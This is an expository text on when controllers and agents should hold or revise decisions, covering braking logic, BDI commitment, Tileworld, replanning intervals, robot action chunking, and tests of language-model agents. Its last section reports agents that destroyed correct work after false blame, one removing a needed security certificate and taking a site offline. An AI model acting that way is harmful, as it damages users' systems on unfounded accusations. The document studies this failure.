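3. **Measure the sensor's errors.** Record how long they last and whether they affect other sensors too. If they outlast the available delay, add a different kind of sensor or compare existing ones, since waiting will not remove the errors.
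4. **Choose the persistence check.** Three alarms in a row use 0.2 s of the vehicle's 0.52 s and leave room for a missed reading. Six in a row use 0.5 s, so one missed reading would make the vehicle brake too late.
5. **Set the hysteresis gap.** Make it wider than the remaining noise. Where one state is safer, make it easy to enter and harder to leave, so that a vehicle brakes promptly but waits for good evidence before releasing the brakes.
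6. **Set the dwell time.** It must be long enough for stability and short enough to fit the remaining time. If the example vehicle needed 1.6 s between modes for stability, emergency braking would have to bypass the timer.
7. **Decide what should latch.** Specify who or what can reset each latch and what evidence they need. A reset should not erase the record of why the latch was set, or the controller may repeat the same mistake.

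The designer should then add up the worst-case delays, because a persistence check and a dwell timer that are each within the limit may exceed it together. When each delay starts also matters. Uber's one-second action suppression began only after the system had detected an emergency, when there was no spare time left.

If the total is too long, the controller can slow the vehicle rather than weaken every check. At 15 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the example vehicle would need only 16 m to stop and would have 1.9 s before it had to brake, up from 0.82 s. The extra time would allow a more reliable check.

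The designer should record the reason for each threshold and delay. Kochenderfer (2010) writes that engineers had built the TCAS logic by hand over many years, and that the justification for some of its rules had been lost. An engineer who inherits such a rule can't easily tell whether a new sensor, a faster aircraft or an accident report is a reason to change it.

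## Choosing how often to reconsider a plan

A controller that chooses between a few modes can compare them almost instantly, but an agent that makes plans, such as a robot working out a delivery route, takes longer, and the world can change while it plans. Its designer has to decide how often it should stop to reconsider, which is much like setting a dwell time.

### Why a plan should resist reconsideration

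The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are useful partly because people don't keep reopening them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned his theory into a design for a software agent. Once an agent has decided to attend a meeting, it can work out how to get there, ignore conflicting invitations, and make other plans assuming it will be there. The decision saves effort only if the agent usually doesn't reconsider it.

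A plan can also reduce the need for revision by leaving details open. Someone who plans to buy a book with cash must change her plan if she spends all her cash at lunch. If she has only planned to buy the book, she can pay by card.

In the design, a filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, keeps some of those options so that the agent can weigh them against the plan. The override has to use much less computation than full deliberation, so it makes mistakes. If it could pick out exactly the options worth a change of plan, the agent could adopt them without deliberating.

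Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that arrives to repair a computer display and has brought a replacement tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is a much cheaper repair |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
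| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, deliberating changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits the inferior tube although a better one is in view, and Bratman and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in its design. An investigator applying the third test for decision rigidity should therefore include the time and effort of thinking as well as the switching cost. That time and effort rarely excuses much when lives are at stake. The crew at Macondo could have spent another hour on the 1,400 psi reading, a trivial delay compared with a blowout.

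Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. Fruitless deliberation shows up in the agent's log, but missed opportunities are harder to count because an agent that ignores an option may never learn what it was worth. An agent that learned only from the errors it could see would therefore become more and more rigid. A designer could prevent this by making the agent deliberate about a small random sample of the options it would normally ignore.

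### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines, in formal logic, three rules for when an agent may drop an intention. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.

- Under **blind commitment**, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- Under **single-minded commitment**, it also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible.
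- Under **open-minded commitment**, it keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

Suppose a courier robot intends to deliver a parcel to an office, then learns that the office has burned down. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver the parcel, while the other two kinds give up. The open-minded robot gives up because, in this logic, an agent can have only goals it believes achievable. If the customer instead cancels the order while the office is still standing, only the open-minded robot has a reason to stop.

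An agent can also follow different rules for its ends and its means. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A courier of this kind would stop if the customer cancelled, but would keep climbing the stairs after finding that the lift was free.

In their logic, Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, even if the office has burned down and that belief must be false. The agent is certain to achieve what it intends only if its beliefs are also true, which no designer can guarantee.

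These rules also treat belief as all or nothing. A single-minded robot that estimates a 1% chance of success still believes success is possible, so it carries on. The rules also don't specify how often the robot should look for new evidence. An open-minded robot that reads its messages once an hour could keep carrying a parcel for most of an hour after the delivery is cancelled.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

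Researchers built Tileworld, a simulated world whose rate of change they could control, to study how often an agent should reconsider its plan. The agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) proposed that the best strategy would depend largely on the environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of Tileworld with no tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to plan. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, cautious agents replanned after every step, and others replanned after a fixed number of steps. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent scored.

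Boldness helped when the world changed slowly and when planning took a long time. The cautious agent's relative performance improved as planning became quicker and the world less stable. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* summarises the experiments as showing that agents that never reconsider do better in slow worlds and cautious agents do best in very fast ones. This summary leaves out planning time, which can matter just as much. If a step takes one unit of time and planning takes four, a bold agent that plans once reaches a hole ten steps away in 14 units. A cautious agent that plans before every step takes 50, and the hole may well have disappeared by then.

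Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and could score more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored significantly more than the least committed at nine of the 11 rates. The exceptions were the slowest world, where scores varied widely, and the fastest, where both agents did very badly.

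As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked, and then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options, so ignoring most of them saves more thinking. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge found that the cautious agent did better than the bold one when planning took no time and the world's rate of change was above about 28 on their scale of 1 to 80. Below that rate, the bold agent did better. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most.

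The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is odd if planning takes no time, because the cautious agent could then have replanned constantly and still made the same moves. The cautious agent must have lost points by choosing worse targets when it reconsidered, so it needs a good way of choosing targets as well as fast planning. Schut and Wooldridge instead appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when little is likely to change.

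### Making reconsideration a decision

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider its plan. They started from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's idea that an agent should treat thinking as one of its possible actions. Thinking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in what the agent does next outweighs the expected harm from the delay.

Calculating that improvement exactly could take longer than making the plan, so the Tileworld agent used a rough test. It divided its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes it expected to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its target was nearer than the result, it kept going. For example, if the average distance was eight steps and the agent expected two new holes, the result was four, so it would continue towards a hole three steps away but reconsider if the hole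 was six steps away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It succeeded partly because the experimenters gave it the rate at which holes tended to appear, which a robot in a real building would have to estimate.

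The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. But their Tileworld test has no term for the cost of planning, although their general theory subtracts it. In the test, a longer planning period favours reconsideration by raising the expected number of new holes, with no penalty for the extra planning time. The result is therefore poor evidence that agents should replan more often when planning takes longer.

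Cariani objects that the two quantities in the test are arbitrary. They don't account for how many points each hole is worth or how close the new holes are. He also doubts that such a simple check of the surroundings should be called reasoning about reasoning. For a designer, the name matters less than whether the check predicts when changing the plan will help.

Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider its plan whenever a conflicting option is good enough on some feature that the agent can assess with almost no effort. A courier robot might reconsider its round when a new job pays three times the usual fee, without first working out how the job would fit in. This lets the agent override its plan with little deliberation, but the designer still has to choose the features and thresholds. The agent could also miss an option that is only slightly better on each feature but much better overall.

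### A simple replanning interval

If there is no such feature to monitor, a designer can have the agent replan at fixed intervals. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the experiments. Suppose an agent makes a new plan every *T* seconds, and each replanning reduces its utility by *c*. Changes that spoil the plan occur at random, on average *r* times per second, and following a spoiled plan reduces utility by *L* per second.

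Planning costs *c*/*T* per second. A change arrives, on average, halfway through an interval, so the agent follows the spoiled plan for about *T*/2 seconds. The total cost per second is therefore about

*c*/*T* + *LrT*/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*Lr*))

With *c* = 0.1, *L* = 1 and one change every 20 seconds (*r* = 0.05), the best interval is 2 seconds. If changes come four times as often (*r* = 0.2), it falls to 1 second. Computer engineers use the same square-root rule to decide how often to save the progress of a long calculation, where *c* is the time each save takes and the loss is the work a crash destroys.

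The table gives the costs per second for *r* = 0.05.

| Interval | Planning | Following spoiled plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 1 s | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 s | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 s | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 8 s | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only a quarter, so a designer can get a useful answer from rough estimates of *c*, *L* and *r*.

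The formula holds only if changes within an interval are rare. It counts a loss for every change, even though a second change can't spoil a plan that the first has already spoiled. At 20 changes a second, the formula gives an interval of 0.1 seconds between plans, and the planning alone causes a loss of 1 per second. An agent that never replanned would lose no more than that. A plan stays good for an average of only 0.05 seconds at this rate, so it saves 0.05, half of what is lost in making it. The agent needs a way of planning that causes less loss, or a way of acting that doesn't depend on details that change so quickly.

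The formula also minimises average loss and does not account for deadlines. For the vehicle in the earlier braking example, reconsidering every 2 seconds might be ideal for choosing a route but would often be too slow to avoid a collision.

### Replanning when something happens

An agent that replans at fixed intervals does so even if nothing has changed, and it doesn't respond to a change until the next scheduled replanning. If detecting changes takes little time or computation, the agent can do better by replanning when it detects one.

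Suppose the agent from the table gets a monitor that detects every change after 0.2 seconds but also gives one false alarm every 10 seconds. The agent then replans 0.15 times a second, which loses it 0.015 per second, and it loses another 0.01 per second while it waits for detections. The total loss is 0.025 per second, a quarter of the loss with the best fixed interval. The monitor is worth having if running it adds less than 0.075 per second to the loss.

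If the monitor misses some changes, the agent may follow a spoiled plan indefinitely, so it should also replan at a fixed interval. This interval can be longer than it would be without the monitor. If the monitor misses one change in five, applying the formula to the missed changes gives an interval of about 4.5 seconds. The total loss rises to about 0.067, still a third less than with fixed-interval replanning alone.

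Kinny and Georgeff tested a simple event rule in which a bold agent dropped its plan when its target hole vanished, so it didn't keep walking there. Manuela Veloso and colleagues developed a more general method in the 1990s. As Schut and Wooldridge describe it, the agent monitors the features of the world that its plan depends on and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. Schut and Wooldridge point out that choosing those features takes knowledge of the task.

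The method detects a broken assumption more easily than a new opportunity. If a courier chose the stairs because the lift was out of order, it should monitor the lift as well as the stairs. A designer therefore has to record why the planner rejected the alternatives.

### Interrupting an option

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a precise result about when to abandon a course of action. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) studies agents that choose among "options". An option is a course of action lasting several steps, such as walking to a door, together with a rule for when it ends. An agent normally follows an option to its end before choosing another.

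Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the expected future reward from continuing option *o* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) the expected future reward from choosing afresh with the agent's existing way of choosing. Sutton and colleagues proved that the agent's expected reward will not fall if it interrupts an option whenever

*V*(*s*) > *Q*(*s*, *o*)

The expected reward rises if the agent has any chance of reaching a situation in which it would interrupt.

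To see why, imagine an agent that can interrupt its plan once and does so only where a fresh choice is worth more than continuing. On average, it cannot do worse than if it had never interrupted. The same argument then applies to a second interruption, and to any number after that. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot crossed a map by heading for one landmark after another. Interruption let it turn towards the next landmark without reaching the current one, which shortened its journey from 600 steps to 474.

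The theorem's apparent support for constant reconsideration depends on assumptions that remove most of the reasons for commitment. It assumes that the agent knows the two values accurately and that the agent's description of the situation includes everything that affects future rewards. It also assumes that comparing the values uses no time or other resources and that switching carries no penalty.

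Inaccurate value estimates can make an agent switch without any benefit. Suppose two options are equally good, but the agent estimates the value of each with a new random error at every step. The other option will look better half the time, so the agent will switch about five times in ten steps. If each switch loses 0.2 in value, the agent loses about 1.0 in total and gains nothing. It should switch only if the other option looks better by more than the loss from switching plus a margin for error in the estimates.

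When agents learned their own options, they tended to learn ones that ended after almost every step, which defeats the purpose of having options. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) gave the agent a small penalty, called a "deliberation cost", each time it chose again, and the agent learned to keep its options for longer. The designer can use this penalty to set the level of commitment. But if the penalty is larger than the time and computation needed to choose would justify, the agent will keep options that it should drop, like the vehicle with the unjustified braking penalty.

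### Planning far ahead and committing to a little

An agent doesn't have to commit to everything it plans. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, measures the situation again, and makes a new plan. A car with such a controller can start to slow for a bend four seconds away while committing to only the next tenth of a second of its plan.

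The designer therefore chooses how far ahead to plan and how much of the plan to carry out before looking again. A short planning horizon makes the car brake too late for the bend. A long execution period makes it slow to respond if a child runs into the road.

An agent that carries out only a little of each plan before replanning can keep switching between two plans that are about equally good. For example, a robot heading straight for a post can pass it on the left or the right. If small measurement errors make its new plans switch between left and right, the robot may keep changing course until it hits the post, even though any of its plans, if followed, would have avoided it.

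### Action chunks in robot learning

This problem is worse for robots that learn by imitating people. If half of the demonstrators passed the post on the left and half on the right, the robot may learn to do either. When it chooses again at every step, it can start to pass on one side and then switch to the other.

Action chunking reduces the number of choices a robot makes. Its policy, the software that turns camera images into movements, outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot executes some or all of them before it uses a new image. The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical robot that makes 50 movements a second and picks left or right at random each time it chooses, while reaching for a cup moving at 10 cm/s.

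| Actions before the next look | Distance the cup moves | Choices in one second | Chance that all choices agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 cm | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 5 cm | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 cm | 5 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.2 cm | 50 | Practically zero |

Real policies are more consistent than this, because a robot that has already moved left can see that left is now the shorter way round. Still, following a plan for longer before reconsidering it keeps the robot to one manoeuvre but makes it slower to respond when the cup moves.

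*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit of longer chunks on simulated two-armed tasks. Average success rose from 1% when the robot chose one action at a time to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, then fell slightly with longer chunks. Nothing in these tasks moved unless the robot moved it, so they tested consistency much more than reactivity. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi and colleagues, 2023) used a compromise in which the robot planned 16 actions and executed eight before planning again. Executing eight worked best on most of the tasks tested.

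### Keeping consistency while looking more often

*Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) describes a way for a robot to check new observations often while keeping its actions consistent. At each decision, the policy generates many possible chunks (short sequences of actions), and the robot picks one using two criteria. The first favours chunks that agree with the robot's earlier plan. The second favours chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained policy and differ from that of a weaker one.

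The first criterion works as a tie-breaker. At the post, some of the new chunks go left and some go right, and the robot picks one that continues in the direction it was already going. If the cup has moved, nearly all the new chunks lead to its new position, so even the one closest to the old plan leads there.

The method could still produce rigidity if the policy is slow to respond to a change. Suppose a hand has just entered the robot's path, and only two of 16 new chunks avoid it. The first criterion would favour one of the other 14 because they are closer to the old plan, and the robot would fail to avoid the hand.

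The method improved performance on seven simulated benchmarks and two tasks with real robots. Its main drawback is the computation it needs. A modern graphics processor can generate the chunks in parallel, but according to *Bidirectional Decoding*, the method may still be too computationally demanding for a low-cost robot that has to make decisions at a high rate.

When a policy is slow to compute, a robot must either pause while it waits or keep moving on an old plan. If it keeps moving, the new chunk of actions may not follow smoothly from what the robot did in the meantime, which makes the arm jerk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with a method called real-time chunking. The robot computes the next chunk while it executes the current one. It treats the actions it will carry out during the computation as fixed and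 generates the rest to follow from them. The old plan has gradually less influence on later actions, so the robot can change them more freely.

The original tests of real-time chunking covered 12 simulated tasks and six tasks with a real two-armed robot that made 50 movements a second. The method raised the policy's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. With up to 200 milliseconds of added delay, the real robot kept working at the same rate, whereas a robot that paused to compute its next actions became slower. A follow-up from December 2025, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed the extra computing time by training the policy to continue from actions that are already fixed. The new version did better than the original at longer delays in simulation and about as well on real box-building and espresso-making tasks.

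Real-time chunking makes movement smooth despite the delay, but the robot still takes time to respond to new evidence. It carries out about six actions, or 0.12 seconds of movement, while it computes a new chunk, including the network delay. If it starts a new chunk every 25 actions and something changes just after the camera takes its picture, the camera takes the next picture half a second later, and the new chunk is ready 0.12 seconds after that. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 31 cm in that time.

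A designer can shorten the wait by starting new chunks more often, as far as the computing time allows. To avoid hitting a person's hand, the robot needs a separate sensor that can stop the arm without waiting for a new plan.

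## Testing whether an agent revises when it should

After setting an agent's thresholds, timers and replanning interval, a designer still has to check whether the whole agent changes course at the right time. An accident shows only how the agent responded to one piece of evidence, and a log of normal operation may contain little evidence strong enough to justify a change. In a test, the designer can present such evidence, along with misleading evidence that looks just as strong.

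### Building the trials

Suppose a software agent plans routes for a delivery van and has chosen one that crosses a bridge. The tester then sends the agent a notice from a traffic feed that the bridge is closed. The feed reports a closure on 90% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 10% of the days when it is open, so a notice has a likelihood ratio of 9. The agent can also check a traffic camera, which takes a few seconds.

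| Trial | What the agent receives | State of the bridge | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The notice, while the van can still turn off | Closed | Take the other crossing |
| Misleading | The same notice at the same point | Open, with traffic visible on the camera | Check the camera and keep the route |
| No challenge | Nothing | Open | Keep the route |
| No commitment | The notice before the agent has chosen a route | Closed | Choose the other crossing |
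| Too late | The notice after the last turning | Closed | Limit the delay, since nothing can prevent it |

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Let the agent commit.** Wait until it has acted on its decision, for example by sending the route to the driver. An agent that has only mentioned the bridge may not have decided anything.
2. **Introduce evidence of known strength.** Use sources whose error rates the tester controls, and vary them from nearly worthless to overwhelming.
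3. **Vary the time.** Send the evidence just after the commitment, midway, and shortly before the last useful moment.
4. **Mix in the misleading trials.** Match them to the valid ones in wording, timing and apparent strength.
5. **Repeat every trial.** Many agents behave differently from run to run, so a single response says little.

The agent needs a source of information besides the notice, such as the camera, to tell valid trials from misleading ones. With only the notice, it would have to treat both kinds alike, and any difference between its two scores would be luck. If a test has no such source, the tester should score each response against the calculated revision threshold, not against the true state of the bridge.

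The trials without a commitment help explain a failure. If the agent acts on the notice before choosing a route but ignores it after choosing the bridge, the commitment caused the failure. If it ignores the notice both times, it probably distrusts the feed.

Varying the strength of the evidence shows how much weight the agent gives it. Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its decision, both mistakes are equally bad, and switching has no downside of its own. It should switch once the likelihood ratio in favor of switching exceeds 4. If the ratio has to reach 16 before the agent switches in half of the trials, the agent is giving the log of the ratio half the weight it should, like the half-weight agent in the braking example.

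The last useful moment to revise is easy to find on a road map but harder in a task such as repairing software. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measured it by restarting an agent from many points along each failed run and counting how often it still succeeded. The paper defined the point of no return as the step after which the success rate was below 15%, with 95% confidence. Finding it took an average of 331 restarts per run. Having another language model read the log takes much less computation but can't replace the restarts. Four language models used this way produced 162 labels for the first mistake, and only seven fell on the steps where the agent's chances of success dropped most.

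A tester can also vary how hard it is to revise a decision. The benchmark in *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives agents tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and then sends a request that contradicts something the agent has already done. It repeats the tasks at four levels of reversibility. Cancelling a draft, for example, is easier than recalling an email.

### What to record

The two basic measures are the share of trials with valid new evidence in which the agent changes to a sound decision in time, and the share of trials with misleading evidence in which it abandons a sound decision. Both are needed because an agent can avoid every false revision by never changing its mind, or make every valid revision by giving in to every challenge.

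Average revision delay can be misleading because agents never revise in some trials. Suppose one agent revises after two seconds in half of the valid trials and never in the rest, while another always revises after four seconds. Averaging only the trials with a revision would make the first agent look twice as fast. The tester should instead report the share of valid trials in which the agent had revised by each moment, up to the last moment when revising would still be useful.

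The tester should record what the agent says separately from what it does, because an agent may write that the bridge is closed and leave the route unchanged. Requests for more information should also be recorded separately, because an agent that checks the camera has neither kept nor changed its decision. Whether the check was wise depends on how much time was left.

A small test can fail to detect serious rigidity. An agent that responds correctly in all 11 valid trials could still miss as many as 24% of valid challenges, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1%, at the same confidence level, takes about 300 trials without a miss.

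### Comparing two agents

The following comparison is an illustration with invented figures. A missed revision costs 10 and a false revision costs 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Revises after a valid challenge | 60% | 95% |
| Revises after a misleading challenge | 10% | 70% |
| Expected loss per challenge if 5% are valid | 0.295 | 0.69 |
| Expected loss per challenge if 50% are valid | 2.05 | 0.60 |

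If *q* is the share of challenges that are valid, A loses 4*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) per challenge and B loses 0.5*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*). A is better only when fewer than about 15% of challenges are valid.

B does worse in both settings than an agent that ignores the evidence. When 5% of challenges are valid, an agent that never revises does better than B, losing 0.50 per challenge. When half are valid, an agent that always revises does better, also losing 0.50. B still beats A in the second setting because missed revisions add so much loss there that an agent should almost always revise, and B comes closer to doing so. A is better at telling valid challenges from invalid ones, so its designer might do well to lower its threshold for revising before choosing B.

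Many tests use equal numbers of valid and misleading challenges and report balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates. On this measure A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.625, so A would rank higher even where B loses less than a third as much. Testers should report the two rates separately. Users can then combine them with the loss from each kind of error and the share of valid challenges where the agent will work. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way there as in the test, but a good agent that has learned that most challenges are misleading will demand more evidence than it did when half of them were valid.

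### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran a test close to this design on language models. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a second model's answer and stated how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The experimenters had invented the second model, so they could decide whether its advice agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half of the conditions, the first model could see its own earlier answer. In the other half, they replaced that answer with "xx", which removed all memory of the choice, something no experimenter can do with a person.

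In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. When it received advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed that answer 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer.

Further experiments ruled out the possibility that the model was simply copying the visible answer without rereading the question. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the experimenters had substituted a wrong one, against 8.8% when they had left its own. The resistance also disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, so it was sticking to the answer because the answer was its own.

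The same model gave opposing advice far too much weight. On a question with two options, an ideal observer would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. The table shows the points at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Ideal switching point | Actual switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
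| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

Advice that is right half of the time on such a question is worthless, yet it usually overturned answers the model held with up to 75% confidence. Across all levels of advice accuracy, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

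These two faults can mask each other. After opposing advice, the model was about 30 percentage points less confident in its answer than it should have been if the answer was hidden, but about 9 points too confident if the answer was visible. Someone who tested only with the answer visible would find a slightly overconfident model and miss the two larger errors that nearly cancelled out.

The experiment measures how the model responded to the advice's stated accuracy, which differed from its real accuracy. The model answered roughly three-quarters of these questions correctly, so advice that always contradicted it was wrong about three-quarters of the time, even when the experimenters called it 90% accurate. Switching was therefore often reasonable given the information the model had, but still made its answer worse.

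GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them than when they were hidden. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint by Kumaran and colleagues. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, reports the same two biases.

### Failing investments and withdrawn facts

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the investment task that Barry Staw had given to business students. When a division the model had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million. When a predecessor had chosen the division, the model gave it $5.18 million. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in both cases. The model therefore revised readily, and it gave a failing division slightly less if it had made the original choice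 itself, whereas Staw's students gave more. But Staw's experiment is famous and the prompts kept its 1967 and 1972 dates, so o4-mini may have recognised the task from its training text.

In the second study, the model advised an executive, and its answers are harder to call rational. It never backed a plan to reinvest in the same division after bad results. Even after good results, it backed reinvesting in only 5.6% of trials and backed moving the money to the other division in 85.8%.

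Two changes to the setup made o4-mini keep funding a failing investment. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the final study, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and needed money for a divorce and a child's tuition. The model gave that division 69% of the budget on average.

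That last figure is weak evidence of decision rigidity, because the model had made no earlier decision itself. It had only read that its character had, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division. The result from the two equal copies is more worrying for anyone hoping to get a fresh view from a second agent. Two copies of the same model reading the same case may just encourage each other.

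*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models change their beliefs in line with the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. The theory requires an agent to accept new information, remain consistent, and give up no more of its old beliefs than it must. On 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, the seven models tested usually accepted the new information but also changed beliefs that it didn't affect.

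Over successive revisions, the models kept relying on withdrawn information and dropped other beliefs for no reason, so they were both too rigid and too ready to revise within the same problem. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better but got worse faster over a series. A test that challenges an agent only once could therefore misrank agents for long tasks.

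### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches, edits files or moves around can fail in more ways than a model answering a question, but several studies of such agents never give them a reason to revise a decision.

Mehta and Datta's measure detects when an agent has settled, but not whether it is wrong. They also tried to make an agent settle by adding an instruction, at the third step of each task, to commit to a line of reasoning. The number of steps then varied 28% less between runs than when they added neutral text of the same length. Compared with an agent that received neither, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction may make an agent more predictable, but it didn't improve accuracy in this experiment, which was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither.

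An agent can also hold a sound belief and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it fetched a key and opened a door on a small grid. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

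The size of this gap is uncertain, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning. The timing result is more useful to a tester. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, and in nearly all the cases they could check, this happened before the model stated a decision in its reasoning. A tester who waits for that statement before introducing new evidence would miss the period just after the model commits. The study introduced no new evidence, and the agent saw the whole grid afresh at every step, so the results could not show whether a correction in the second half of the reasoning would still have changed the decision.

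Agents can recover from bad evidence if good evidence follows. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents answering questions received misleading tool results early in the task. They regained much of the lost performance when later calls returned accurate results, but when the results stayed misleading, they did worse than with no feedback.

An agent that accepts a correction must also work out which of its earlier steps still hold. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) tested this with users who changed their goal partway through a task. If a user choosing a hotel decides to stay near the airport, the list of well-rated hotels is out of date too, even though the required rating hasn't changed. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings from reusing work when it judged each finished step separately, and 90% when it only identified the kind of change and ordinary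 software worked out which steps it affected.

In another of Chowdhury's tests, agents that kept their finished work and the whole conversation passed 11% of tasks, no better than agents that started again. Replacing the conversation with a note of what was done and what remained raised this to 52%. The old conversation may have kept the agents working toward the old goal, although a shorter text might have helped for other reasons. In both tests, the user changed the goal but did not contradict anything the agent believed.

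### Complaints against models of 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested recent models, and the most common fault they found was false revision.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct, but a message then blamed it for a later problem. The agent had no access to the facts that would settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for them. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

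In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the site needed the certificate, then removed it and took the secure site offline. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

The software around the model also mattered. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code, a program that gives a model its tools, and in 43.1% of runs in OpenCode, a rival program. Testers should therefore test the whole agent, including this software, and repeat the test after changing any part of it.

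Requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before it undoes verified work reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% for two of the models. However, every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all messages would have scored perfectly. The rule also counts only evidence in the agent's own workspace, so it could prevent the agent from acting on a true complaint whose proof is elsewhere.

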